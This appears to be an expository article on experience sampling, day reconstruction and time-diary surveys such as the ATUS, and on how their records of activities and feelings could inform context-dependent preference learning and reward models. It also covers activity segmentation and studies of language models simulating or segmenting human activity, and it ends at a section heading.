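# Using experience sampling and time-use data to learn context-dependent human preferences

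## What do these methods record, and what is a context-dependent preference?

Experience sampling, the day reconstruction method and the time diary are survey methods for recording how people spend their days. In experience sampling, people answer a short questionnaire several times a day about that moment or one just before it. In the day reconstruction method (DRM), they recall the previous day, split it into episodes and rate how they felt in each. A time diary lists the day's activities in order, with start and end times. Time diaries are the core of national surveys such as the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the US government has run since 2003.

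Researchers built these methods to study mood, illness, housework and leisure. The records may also help people build software that has to guess what someone wants, because people often want different things at seven in the morning with a train to catch than on a Sunday afternoon. A diary entry or momentary report records both the activity and its situation, which a log of purchases or clicks often doesn't.

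Three kinds of evidence are easy to confuse: how long people do something, how they feel while doing it, and whether they want it or would endorse it on reflection. A man may spend two hours a day commuting, dislike nearly all of it, and still think he was right to take the job.

### Experience sampling

Researchers collected repeated reports of people's feelings before they had electronic devices to prompt them. *SEMA3* (O'Brien, Dozo and colleagues, 2024), a paper presenting a free smartphone survey platform, describes an early study in which nine adults reported their feelings about once an hour for 30 days. Such studies stayed rare, probably because participants had to remember to fill in the form. In the 1970s the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his group at the University of Chicago solved this problem by giving people pagers that beeped at unpredictable times, and he and Reed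 Larson developed the procedure into what they called the experience sampling method. Participants were typically beeped seven to ten times a day for a week. Each time, they took a couple of minutes to write down where they were, what they were doing, who was with them and what was on their mind, and then rated their mood. The Chicago form also had an item on whether they wished to be doing the activity at all, which many later questionnaires leave out.

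Handheld computers, and then phones, replaced the pagers. Health researchers often call much the same procedure ecological momentary assessment, and some add physical measurements such as blood pressure. O'Brien and colleagues report that most studies of this kind last between one and four weeks.

In a recent example, *Patterns of ongoing thought in the real world*, Mulholland, Chitiz and colleagues (2025) studied how everyday thoughts relate to mental health in 261 students at Queen's University in Canada. An app sent each student eight notifications a day for five days, at random times between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. and at least half an hour apart. Students answered questions about the moment just before each notification. They rated their thoughts on sixteen scales from 1 to 10, such as whether the thoughts involved other people, were intrusive, or distracted them from the task. They then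 rated their stress and reported their company (in the room and online, separately), the kind of place they were in, and their main activity, which they picked from a list of 21.

Because the prompts arrive at random times, the share that arrive during an activity estimates the share of time a person spends on it. The estimate is rough for one person. Of 40 prompts over 80 hours, about four will arrive during an activity that takes up a tenth of that time, and more often than not, none will arrive during a single hour of choir practice. The prompts also don't measure how long any particular occasion lasted.

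### The day reconstruction method

Many researchers regard real-time reports as the best available data on feelings because they depend little on memory. But in *National Time Accounting* (2009), the economist Alan Krueger, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues judged them too expensive and burdensome for large representative samples. That objection is somewhat weaker now that smartphones are common. Kahneman, Krueger and three colleagues had designed the DRM as a substitute that a person could complete in one sitting.

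*The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) reproduces the forms, which come in four packets. The respondent finishes each packet before opening the next.

The first packet contains questions about satisfaction with life, home and job, and about age, income and household. These come first so that recalling yesterday cannot affect the answers. The second packet is a diary of that day. The respondent notes when she woke and went to sleep, then divides the day into episodes, like scenes in a film. She gives each episode a name, rough times and a few words on what happened and how it felt. She keeps the diary and nobody else reads it, so she can write down things she would not tell a researcher.

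In the third packet she goes through the episodes again, this time for the researchers. For each episode she gives the times, where she was, whom she was interacting with, and what she was doing, ticking as many as apply of 16 activities and "other". Then she rates twelve feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much): impatient for it to end, happy, frustrated, depressed, competent, hassled, warm, angry, worried, enjoying myself, criticized, and tired. The order of the packets matters because someone who knew these ratings were coming might reconstruct a different day, for example by leaving out episodes she did not want to rate. The fourth packet covers yesterday as a whole, the job, personality and sleep, and includes one question directly about wanting, which is whether the respondent would prefer to work more hours, fewer, or about the same.

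*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) introduced the method in *Science*, using reports from 909 employed women in Texas. The women came to a central location, were paid $75 and usually took 45 to 75 minutes. In one shorter version, SOEP's *Day Reconstruction Method* module for a long-running German household panel, participants mark every episode as pleasant or not pleasant, then rate only three randomly chosen episodes in detail.

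### Time diaries and the American Time Use Survey

Time-budget studies, which ask how many hours people spend on activities such as work, sleep and housework, go back to the early twentieth century and for most of that time did not measure feelings. The economist F. Thomas Juster tried to add feelings by asking people to rate activities in general. His interviewers read out a list that included cooking, repairs, child care and the respondent's job, and asked for a rating of each from 0 (dislikes it a great deal) to 10 (enjoys it a great deal). He wanted to know "whether you like doing something, not whether you think it is important to do." Krueger and colleagues share his aim but reject his question. They argue that someone asked how much she enjoys child care in general consults her beliefs about it, including how much a parent ought to enjoy it, and has no good way of averaging hundreds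 of actual afternoons. They therefore insist on asking people to rate particular episodes.

The ATUS is a diary of the older kind. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers spoke to about 6,100 people in 2025, when a government shutdown halted the work for six weeks. The sample comes from households that have just finished their last interview for the monthly labour force survey. Interviewers telephone one person aged 15 or over in each household, once, about a day that survey staff assign in advance, with weekends deliberately overrepresented. The respondent lists each activity in order from 4 a.m. that day to 4 a.m. the next and says how long it lasted. For everything except sleep, washing and other personal care, the interviewer also asks where it took place and who was there. If the respondent did two things at once, the interviewer records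 only the one the respondent names as the main activity, but asks separately about having a child under 13 in one's care. Coders then give each activity a six-digit code.

Krueger and colleagues designed the Princeton Affect and Time Survey to find out whether questions about feelings could fit into such a call. Gallup interviewed 3,982 US residents by telephone between May and August 2006. Respondents first described the whole day, in 17.8 episodes on average. A computer then randomly selected three fifteen-minute intervals, each from a different episode, with an episode's chance of selection proportional to its length. For each interval, respondents rated pain, happiness, tiredness, stress, sadness and interest from 0 to 6. The order of the questions varied at random between respondents. This was necessary because order affected the answers, with average happiness at 4.35 when the interviewer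 asked about it first and 3.99 when the interviewer asked about it last.

The ATUS well-being module follows this design closely. It ran in 2010, 2012 and 2013, and again from March to December 2021. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Well-being Module Questionnaire* (2020), the interviewer reminds the respondent of three activities from the diary and asks, in random order, how happy, tired, stressed and sad she felt during each and how much pain she had. Instead of asking about interest, the interviewer then asks how meaningful she considered the activity, and finally whether she was interacting with anyone.

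An error in the earlier rounds (2010, 2012 and part of 2013) caused activities at or near the end of the diary to be selected too rarely, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Well-Being Module Microdata Files*. The last activity is often a long stretch of television. The Bureau adjusted the statistical weights to compensate.

### One evening, recorded three ways

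Maria, a hypothetical nurse, gets home at 6:15 p.m. on a Tuesday and cooks until 7:00 with the radio on and her nine-year-old daughter beside her. They eat with Maria's husband until 7:30. Then Maria helps with maths homework, which ends in tears at 8:10. She watches television until 10:30, scrolling on her phone for much of that time, and stops at 9:00 for a ten-minute call from her mother, who is ill. She had meant to go to choir practice but was too tired.

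| Method | What the record holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling, prompts at 6:40 and 9:05 | Cooking at home with daughter: happy 5, tired 4. On the phone with her mother: happy 1, worried 5. | Dinner, homework and television; the length of anything |
| Day reconstruction, next day | Four episodes with times and twelve ratings each. Happiness: cooking 5, dinner 5, homework 2, television 3. For homework, also frustrated 5, impatient for it to end 5, warm 3. | The worry during the call, which disappears into the rating for television unless Maria lists the call as its own episode |
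| ATUS, next day | Cooking 45 minutes, dinner 30, homework help 40, television 50, phone call 10, television 80, with place and company | The radio and the scrolling; all feelings, unless the well-being module is running and picks one of these activities |

The two next-day records also depend on how well Maria remembers, and the first record depends on her answering the phone's prompt while her mother is talking.

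The choir practice Maria missed appears in none of the three records. This is the most important gap for learning preferences, because all three methods record what a person did and very little about what she might have done instead. A few items come closer to recording a preference. "Impatient for it to end" is close to a wish, and the module's question about meaning is close to an endorsement. But two hours and ten minutes of television with a happiness rating of 3 doesn't show whether Maria preferred watching television to going to choir, or would have gone if someone had offered her a lift.

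### Experienced utility and decision utility

Economists have names for part of this difference. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) define decision utility as the weight of an outcome in a decision, which an observer infers from choices, and experienced utility as the pleasure or displeasure of living through the outcome. Jeremy Bentham meant experienced utility when he wrote about utility in 1789. Modern economists have mostly used decision utility instead. They argue that feelings cannot be measured, and that choices make measuring them unnecessary because a rational person who cares about pleasure will choose whatever brings it.

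The 1997 paper answers the first reason by pointing out that loudness and warmth are also private experiences, and that psychologists measure both with some success. It answers the second with the example of a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters. One gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten and is indifferent between them. His decision utilities for the two toasters are equal even though his experienced utilities are very different. The case is extreme, but the argument needs only some gap between what people expect to feel and what they later feel, and the paper cites experiments in which people with normal memories make systematic mistakes of this kind.

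An outcome usually lasts a while, so the theory builds its value from moments. Krueger and colleagues apply the idea to a diary by multiplying the length of each episode, t, by the average feeling during it, v, and adding up:

U = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + t₃v₃ + …

With Maria's happiness ratings from the DRM, the sum divided by the 255 minutes gives an average of 3.4. A plain average over the four episodes would give 3.75, because it counts half an hour of dinner as heavily as the whole block of television. An advantage over working backwards from choices is that the formula doesn't require her to have spent her evening wisely. However, it requires her feeling in each episode to be independent of the time she gave to the others. Krueger and colleagues concede that exercise may violate this condition, since a run can lift someone's mood for the rest of the day.

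Neither kind of utility captures endorsement. Maria may rate the homework lowest of everything she did that evening and still think it is the part she would least like to have skipped. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin limit their theory to cases where a separate value judgement has made experienced utility the relevant standard.

### Context-dependent preference

Write u(a, c, p) for the value of activity a to person p in context c. The context can include the time, the place, the company, the person's bodily state and whatever she is trying to get done. Person p has a context-dependent preference between activities a and b if there are two contexts, c and c′, for which

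u(a, c, p) > u(b, c, p) but u(a, c′, p) < u(b, c′, p).

A preference is context-dependent if a person's ranking of two activities reverses when the situation changes. Suppose that on a free Saturday afternoon, phoning a friend has a value of 6 for Maria and watching television has a value of 4, so she would rather phone. After a ten-hour shift, the values are 2 and 3, so she would rather watch television.

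Both activities are worth less to her after the shift, but that drop alone would not make her preference context-dependent. If tiredness had lowered the value of every activity by three points, the values would be 3 and 1, and she would still prefer the phone call. In general, if u is the sum of an activity term and a context term, the context term cancels out when two activities are compared in the same context. A preference can reverse only if there is an interaction, meaning that the context changes the value of some activities more than others. So the finding that people are happier at weekends is not evidence that they want different things at weekends.

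Some of the clearest cases of changing value come from bodily state. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin point out that salt tastes better to someone short of sodium, and that the pleasure of food falls during a meal and can turn negative once a person is full. Daily-life surveys record little about bodily state. The ATUS module covers tiredness and pain, but none of the forms described above covers hunger.

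A reversal involves four values of u for one person, one for each of two activities in each of two contexts. A momentary report or a rated episode supplies at most one of these, so the other three must come from other moments. Experience sampling collects dozens of reports per person and has a fair chance of capturing all four for common activities. The ATUS module has only three rated activities from one day per person, so an analyst has to fill the gaps with other people's answers and assume that those people are alike in the relevant way.

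The definition also leaves open what u measures. If u is experienced utility, the result is a ranking by feeling, and if u is decision utility, it is a ranking by choice, which is closer to what most people mean by a preference. Treating a ranking by feeling as a ranking by choice is an assumption that needs evidence.

### How a system learns preferences, and how to test it

A preference-learning system is software that estimates what people want from data about them and acts on the estimate. Many such systems contain a reward model, a learned function r that scores an action or output by how much people are likely to want it. Designers can also give the model a description of the context, c. The training data are usually comparisons in which a person picks one of two options. A common formula, published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, converts the scores into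 the probability of choosing a over b, 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a, c) − r(b, c)])). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in score, so comparisons made within one context show which activity people prefer there, but not whether they are better off in that context than in another. A model trained on ratings learns to predict the rating itself. This preserves the overall level, but the model also picks up differences in how people use the scale, since one person's 4 may be another's 6. After training, the system picks the option with the highest score, or developers use the scores to train a second model to produce high-scoring outputs.

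To evaluate the reward model, developers hold back some of the comparisons and count how often it ranks the two options as the person did. Guessing gets half of them right, and no model should be expected to reach 100 percent, because people don't always give the same answer when they face the same pair twice. For context-dependent preferences, it matters which comparisons are held back. If they are further moments from people already in the training data, a model can do well by learning each person's average tastes. Holding back whole people or whole kinds of situation makes the test harder and more informative. Overall accuracy can also hide a model's failure to learn how preferences change with context. If a person's ranking reverses in one situation out of ten, a model that ignores context can still be right 90 percent of the time, so the reversals should be scored separately. Accuracy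 also measures only agreement with the recorded data. A model trained on happiness ratings may predict those ratings very well, but testing whether people want what a system does with the predictions requires letting the system act and asking the people affected to judge the result.

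## Where does one activity end and the next begin?

A system that learns how much people want each activity needs a list of activities, and somebody has to decide where each one starts and stops. This decision matters little for the day's total. In the sum U = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + …, cutting an episode in two leaves the total unchanged, provided each rating is a true average of how the person felt. But the decision can greatly change the ratings of individual activities. Maria's worry was 5 during her mother's ten-minute call. If it was 0 for the rest of the 140-minute block of television, the average over the block is about 0.4, and on a whole-number scale she would probably tick 0.

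### How people divide what they see

Psychologists study these divisions with a task that Darren Newtson introduced in the 1970s. People watch a film and press a button whenever they think one meaningful unit of activity has ended and another has begun. In *Exogenous features versus prior experiences modulate different subregions of the right IPL*, a study of memory, one group did this after a chance to practise. They pressed 140 times on average, with a standard deviation of 33.5, so some people divided the film much more finely than others. Participants detected an average of 76 of the boundaries that the researchers had marked in advance, with individuals ranging from 60 to 98. They agreed well on a core set of boundaries, but many of their presses, perhaps nearly half, fell elsewhere.

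Researchers usually express the agreement as a score. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes the procedure. The researchers divide the film into one-second bins, calculate the proportion of participants who pressed in each, and correlate each person's presses with this group profile. They then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, because someone who presses very rarely or very often cannot reach as high a correlation as someone in between, however well placed the presses are.

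The number of units also depends on the instructions. In *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity*, participants first practised on a 155-second video of someone building a boat from Duplo blocks. Anyone who found fewer than three units had to watch it again and identify a few more, without knowing that three was the minimum. The researchers wanted everyone to work at a similar level of detail before moving on to videos of tai chi and gyoza making.

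Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues proposed event segmentation theory in 2007 to explain why people agree as much as they do about where one activity ends and the next begins. According to the theory, a person watching someone else keeps a working model of the activity, such as "she is making dinner", and uses it to predict the next few moments. The observer keeps this model until prediction errors suddenly rise, then replaces it and experiences the change as a boundary. For example, someone watching a cook fill a pan may expect her to light the hob, but not to put down her knife and pick up her car keys. Changes of goal, place or company often upset predictions, so boundaries tend to fall there.

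The process runs on several timescales at once. A brief failure of prediction may end a fine unit, such as chopping an onion, while the coarser unit of making dinner continues. Coarse boundaries usually coincide with fine ones, so fine units nest within coarse ones.

Prediction error may not be the whole explanation. Anna Schapiro and colleagues (2013) showed people long sequences of images in which every image had the same number of equally likely successors, so no step was more surprising than any other. People still tended to mark a boundary when the sequence moved from one cluster of closely linked images to another, which suggests they had learned which images belonged together.

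Untrained people can find the boundaries between activities and agree on many of them, which is encouraging for survey designers. But the experiments mostly asked people to divide a few minutes of someone else's behaviour as they watched it. A respondent in a daily-life survey has to divide sixteen hours of her own behaviour from memory.

### How surveys cut up the day

The day reconstruction method lets respondents decide where one episode ends and the next begins. The instructions used in *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* explain that an episode has no fixed definition, and that a change of place, company or activity can begin a new one. Much the same changes mark event boundaries in event segmentation theory. The web version in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments* gives more guidance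 on length. It mentions that many people define episodes of between 15 minutes and two hours, though it encourages respondents to list as many as they like.

People divide a day into different numbers of episodes, which makes their ratings harder to compare. In Pilch's *As cold as a fish?* (2020), 270 Polish university students reconstructed a day and listed an average of 11.3 episodes, with a range from 3 to 18. In *Positive distraction in daily activities as a predictor of good coping*, 329 people described a day early in the COVID-19 pandemic and listed an average of 11.2, with more variation between people. If a student divides sixteen waking hours into three episodes, each of her ratings covers more than five hours on average, while a student with sixteen episodes rates about one hour at a time.

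Many European countries use a paper grid instead. Under Eurostat's guidelines for harmonised time-use surveys, each line of the diary covers ten minutes. The respondent writes the main activity in her own words and uses other columns for any parallel activity, where she was and who was with her. The ten-minute divisions have no psychological meaning, so analysts recover episodes afterwards by joining neighbouring lines with the same entry. Short events can disappear. A seven-minute phone call that starts at 9:06 takes up four minutes of one line and three of the next, so if the respondent writes down whatever filled most of each line, the call isn't recorded as a main activity.

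In the ATUS, respondents divide their day into activities, but staff decide how to classify each one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a six-digit code, with 17 major categories and two further levels of detail. Interior cleaning, for example, is 020101, where 02 is household activities and 0201 is housework. Some of the rules depend on purpose more than behaviour. Coders classify travel by the reason for the trip, and the published figures count driving to a stadium as leisure and sports. Two people driving on the same road can therefore be counted in different categories, such as leisure and work.

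Analysts often regroup the codes to suit their own questions. In *Hierarchical Semi-Markov Models with Duration-Aware Dynamics for Activity Sequences*, Dube, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this to forecast household electricity demand. They converted the diaries of 252,808 ATUS respondents into a European-style grid of 144 ten-minute slots and reduced several hundred codes to 14 states. Television, computer use and phone calls at home became one state because they involve similar equipment. Work, shopping and travel became "out of home". This grouping is sensible for forecasting electricity use, but a model of what people want could learn almost nothing from a category that includes both time at the office and time at the beach.

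The Princeton survey used separate units for activities and feelings. Krueger and colleagues followed the ATUS rules for the diary and recorded 17.8 episodes a day, well above the eleven or so in the two reconstruction studies, although the samples were also very different. Respondents then rated fifteen-minute intervals instead of whole episodes, so someone who worked from one o'clock until five did not have to average four hours of feelings. But the computer could pick each episode only once, so the data cannot show whether her mood changed during those hours.

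### An hour in the kitchen

All these rules work poorly when people do several things at once. Suppose that on four evenings Maria spends an hour making dinner while her nine-year-old daughter is in the kitchen. On two evenings she also listens to a podcast, and her happiness is 5. On the other two she listens to nothing, and her happiness is 3. An ATUS interviewer would call her only once, so the four evenings can stand for four similar respondents.

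The interviewer records one main activity. If the respondent can't choose, the interviewer records the one she mentioned first. On the evenings without a podcast, Maria says she was cooking. The table shows how the four-hour total depends on her answer for the other two evenings.

| Main activity on podcast evenings | Minutes of cooking | Minutes of listening | Minutes of child care as main activity | Minutes of secondary child care | Average happiness while cooking |
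|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 240 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 4 |
| Podcast | 120 | 120 | 0 | 240 | 3 |
| Looking after her daughter | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 3 |

Maria's evenings are the same in every row. If she names only cooking, her enjoyment of the podcast is attributed to cooking, and a system trained on that record will overestimate how much she likes cooking in silence. If she names only the podcast, the system may infer that she enjoys podcasts in general, when perhaps she only likes them while her hands are busy.

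Her daughter still appears in the record because a separate question covers children under 13. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, adults living with a child under 13 averaged 5.1 hours a day of secondary care (care given during other activities) in 2025, including 1.9 hours during leisure and 1.2 during household activities. Care as a main activity took 2.3 hours a day in households with a child under six, and 47 minutes where the youngest was between 6 and 17. No similar question covers podcasts, music or scrolling on a phone.

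A European diary would do somewhat better, since Maria could enter cooking as the main activity and the podcast as the parallel one, and her daughter would appear under company. On the original day reconstruction form, she can tick every activity that applies, but she gives only one set of ratings for all of them. An analyst who then averages happiness over cooking episodes and over child-care episodes uses the same rating in both averages. Treating each combination as a separate activity would avoid this, but 16 activities make 120 possible pairs, and most of them would have very little data.

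### Would other units predict feelings better?

Krueger and colleagues sorted activities by how people felt during them. For each of 72 activity codes, they calculated average ratings of happiness, tiredness, stress, sadness, interest and pain. They then used k-means clustering to divide the activities into six groups so that the activities' ratings were as close as possible to their group's average, with common activities counting for more. They chose six groups mainly because that number was manageable.

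The resulting groups cut across the official categories. Household activities, a single major category in the ATUS, are split among four groups. Pet care is grouped with parties, worship and sport. Cooking and gardening are in a fairly neutral group with television, and cleaning and laundry are among the dull chores. Home repairs and vehicle maintenance are grouped with paid work. Childcare is also split, since playing with children resembles listening to music, while general care of older children is in the same group as a main job. A system trained on the 17 major categories would average over these differences.

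The groups are fairly stable. When the researchers removed each respondent's personal average, to account for cheerful people choosing different activities from gloomy ones, 83 percent of activities (weighted by how common they were) stayed in the same group. Individual placements deserve more caution. Care of older children is grouped with paid work because both are tiring and stressful, but its average happiness is 4.54, compared with 3.83 for a main job outside the home. The clustering gives a point of tiredness the same weight as a point of happiness, and parents might weigh them differently. It also starts from the existing activity codes, so it can merge codes but can't show that one should be split.

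Driving is a good candidate for splitting. Krueger and colleagues describe a study by Norbert Schwarz, Kahneman and Jing Xu of whether people feel better when driving more valuable cars. They felt better only in the 2 percent of driving episodes classed as "driving for fun". On the way to work or the shops, the car's value made no difference. Coding driving by purpose would reveal this pattern, which a single code for driving would hide.

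*An exploratory study on the impact of daily activities* compares activity, company and place more directly, using 2,219 momentary reports from older adults who lived independently. The researchers put each person's pleasure ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were nine or ten points higher during leisure than during other activities, about six points higher with someone than alone, and only about two points higher away from home than at home. Activity therefore showed the largest difference, but the researchers gave each variable just two values. "With someone" covers both close friends and tiresome neighbours, and "leisure" partly describes an activity's purpose. A fairer test would use detailed codes for each variable to predict ratings that were not used to fit the model, and then compare the errors.

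On this evidence, activity codes are worth keeping, but broad ones need added information about who the person is with and why they are doing the activity. Companions are easy to record, while purpose is harder because an observer can see that someone is driving but not always why.

### Simulated days with too many pieces

How the day is divided into activities also matters when developers use activity records to simulate people. Many simulators choose the next activity based on the current one, and the simplest assume that a person is equally likely to stop at any moment. Dube and colleagues found that the chance of stopping depends on how long the person has been doing the activity. Cooking, for example, most often lasts 20 to 30 minutes, and sleep about eight hours. On diaries held back from training, a model that explicitly represented durations predicted activity sequences significantly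 better than one that didn't.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, tested whether language models can reproduce whole working days. They used 11 cameras to record 43 hours of activity in a four-room office over one working week. Of the 55 people on the recordings, they analysed the five who were there for long enough. Human annotators labelled each person at each moment as using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone, or out of the room. An episode was an unbroken stretch with one label.

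The researchers then had three language models simulate the five workers, with six ways of telling the models about them:

- a name and pronouns only
- a profile that included the worker's own description of their habits
- a profile with habits inferred from the recordings
- a profile with two real days as examples
- a profile plus statistics from the recordings, which took over the choice of activity
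- the inferred habits and the statistics together, with the language model helping to choose

The statistics covered which activity tended to follow which, what each person did at different times of day, and how long episodes lasted. With these statistics, the simulated workers divided their time almost exactly as the real ones did. The divergence between the two distributions (zero when they are identical) was 0.010, compared with 0.19 to 0.24 under the other four conditions.

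The simulations were less accurate about the order and length of activities. Real workers changed activity 26.7 times a day on average. Simulated workers made 38.0 more changes with statistics alone and 32.3 more with the combined method, more than twice as many as real workers in both cases. The other methods produced 10.8 to 15.0 too few changes. The statistical methods also made each worker's days too similar to one another. Cheng and colleagues suggest that taking earlier activities into account, as well as the current one, might produce more coherent days.

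Comparing total hours cannot detect this fault. Four hours at a computer in two long sessions and four hours in twenty short ones give the same total, but someone who wants to concentrate would hardly consider the two days equivalent.

The statistical methods did well partly because they were tested on the same days that supplied their statistics. When the researchers held out one day at a time, the divergence rose to between 0.071 and 0.075, still far below the 0.28 to 0.30 of the other methods. The excess changes remained, at 32.5 and 27.2 a day. Five people in one office are too few for the exact figures to apply elsewhere, though the same pattern appeared with all three language models. The cameras recorded nothing about intentions, and Cheng and colleagues propose adding experience sampling to find out why people switched.

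### Do language models put the boundaries where people do?

If language models could find the boundaries between activities, researchers could divide long recordings or written accounts of a day without asking anyone to press a button. Early work used stories. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2023), researchers gave GPT-3 a simplified version of the instructions that human participants receive, and its divisions resembled theirs. *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) applied the same kind of prompt to GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0. The model has to copy the story exactly and add a line break wherever a new event starts.

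Results on video, which is closer to daily life, are mixed. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 18,000 short clips that several people had divided into events. Of the boundaries the model marked, 85 percent matched a human one, but it found only 55 percent of the human boundaries. It did better with help from a simple algorithm that compares video frames and proposes moments where the picture changes. Together they found 81 percent of the human boundaries, although only 69 percent of the boundaries they marked matched a human one. Newer models may need less help from such an algorithm.

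The researchers then asked the model to accept or reject individual candidate boundaries in recordings from cameras that people wore for hours at a time. Ten people judged 100 of the same candidates. The model agreed with the majority about as well as individual people did, and it mostly differed from the majority where people were divided. This is good evidence that the model can judge a proposed boundary, but it doesn't show how many boundaries the algorithm failed to propose.

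Episodes marked in video are also much shorter than those reported in surveys. Kang and colleagues looked for broad transitions but still found 5,282 boundaries in 266 hours of video, or about one every three minutes. At that rate, a waking day would have around 300 episodes, whereas people reconstructing the previous day report about eleven. Matching such recordings to diary ratings would require merging the small units into larger ones, and the video alone may not show which units served the same purpose.

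Labelling segments may be harder than finding their boundaries. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The reader did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reader's boundaries agreed at 0.47 to 0.73. The labels agreed at only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the reader had invented the labelling scheme. Three families of language models, each run ten times in fresh sessions, repeated their labels much more consistently, at 0.50 to 0.85, and showed no regular gap between boundary and label agreement.

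One reader of ancient myths is weak evidence about daily life, and the models' runs were much closer together in time than the reader's. The difficulty also depends on the labels. The annotators in the office study reached 0.86 with labels such as "use phone", which anyone can check by looking. Deciding whether a person on the phone is relaxing, keeping in touch with family or putting off work takes the kind of interpretation that Shvets found to be unstable. A model that gives the same answer every time may be repeating the same mistake.

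## Which activities feel good or meaningful, and how much does the situation matter?

Researchers can rank activities by averaging people's ratings of how they felt during each one. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) does this for 19 activities, using data from a day reconstruction study of 909 employed women in Texas. It uses two scores. Net affect is the average of three positive feelings (happy, warm, enjoying myself) minus the average of six negative ones (frustrated, depressed, hassled, angry, worried, criticized), all rated from 0 to 6. The U-index, where U stands for "unpleasant" or "undesirable", is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative.

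Krueger and colleagues did much the same with the Princeton Affect and Time Survey. Its respondents rated fewer feelings, so an interval counts as unpleasant if they rated stress, sadness or pain higher than happiness.

| Activity | Net affect, Texas | U-index, Texas | Happiness, Princeton | U-index, Princeton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising (in Texas, after work) | 4.15 | 7.3% | 4.74 | 13.5% |
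| Relaxing | 3.96 | 7.8% | 4.34 | 13.4% |
| Eating (in Texas, dinner) | 3.94 | 7.4% | 4.57 | 9.7% |
| Exercise | 3.85 | 8.8% | 5.08 | 7.4% |
| Prayer and worship | 3.78 | 10.5% | 4.97 | 6.4% |
| Television | 3.65 | 9.5% | 3.91 | 18.1% |
| Cooking | 3.27 | 13.8% | 4.02 | 19.0% |
| Housework | 2.99 | 16.1% | 3.55 | 24.0% |
| Childcare | 2.99 | 19.9% | 4.63 | 15.6% |
| Paid work | 2.68 | 21.1% | 3.80 | 26.9% |

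In Texas, intimate relations ranked highest, with a net affect of 4.83, and the morning commute ranked lowest, with 2.09. Even the commute was unpleasant only 29 percent of the time. Most people feel more good than bad during most of what they do, so these rankings mainly separate pleasant activities from less pleasant ones.

The two studies agree fairly well. Across the 14 activities that Krueger and colleagues could match, the correlation between the two surveys' average happiness ratings was 0.78. Childcare is the largest exception, with happiness about half a point lower in Texas. The Texas sample contained only working women, which may explain part of the gap. Krueger and colleagues also suspect that people interviewed by telephone think more about childcare in general and less about the particular occasion.

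Such a ranking also depends on who does each activity. When Krueger and colleagues removed each respondent's average, the U-index for medical care fell from 29.0 to 22.6 percent, because people who needed it also had a worse time during the rest of the day. For exercise it rose from 7.4 to 11.9 percent, because people who exercise are more cheerful anyway. The order of the activities hardly changed. However, the adjustment can't correct for people choosing when to do an activity. If someone swims only on days when she feels up to it, her average rating for swimming is a poor forecast of how she would feel on a day when a system persuaded her to swim.

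### Two scores for a whole day

Juster used the term process benefit for the satisfaction a person gets while doing an activity, apart from what it produces. Someone may enjoy painting a house, for example, whether or not she later enjoys living in it. Krueger and colleagues estimate an episode's process benefit as the average feeling during it, so the duration-weighted sum introduced earlier adds up the process benefits of a day.

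For the U-index, let t again be the length of an episode, and let I be 1 if its highest negative rating is strictly above its highest positive one, and 0 otherwise. Then

U-index = (I₁t₁ + I₂t₂ + I₃t₃ + …) / (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …)

The U-index of a group is the plain average of its members' scores.

Suppose a woman works for four hours, with happiness at 3 and stress at 4. She then has dinner for an hour, with happiness at 5 and no negative feeling above 1, and watches television for three hours, with happiness at 3 and no negative feeling above 2. The happiness sum is 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 26, or 3.25 per hour. Her strongest feeling is negative only during work, so the U-index is 4/8, or 0.5. Work and television count equally per hour in the happiness sum but differently in the U-index, which also reflects her stress.

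The U-index depends only on the order of the feelings within each episode. If a more reserved person had the same day but gave every rating one point lower, her mean happiness would be 2.25 and her U-index would still be 0.5. The U-index also stays the same under any other way of using the scale, as long as stronger feelings get higher numbers and the person rates good and bad feelings by the same standard. Someone who readily reports happiness but is reluctant to admit to stress will get a U-index that is too low. In a small test, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked ten people whether the feeling they had rated highest was really their strongest, and all ten said yes, which is some reassurance. The order of the questions, which shifted average happiness in the Princeton survey, made no significant difference to the U-index.

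However, the U-index does not measure how strong the feelings are. In the invented day, stress at work could rise from 4 to 6 and the index would stay at 0.5. But if stress stayed at 4 and happiness at work rose by one point, the two would tie and the index would drop to 0. In Texas, prayer had a higher net affect than television but also a slightly higher U-index, because the index does not reflect how intense some people's positive feelings are during prayer.

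The index also depends on which feelings the questionnaire includes. If it had included boredom, and the woman had rated hers a 4 while watching television, her U-index would have been 0.875. The Texas and Princeton scores use different lists of feelings, so their levels are not comparable, even though the overall averages (17.7 and 18.6 percent) are close.

### Happiness and meaning

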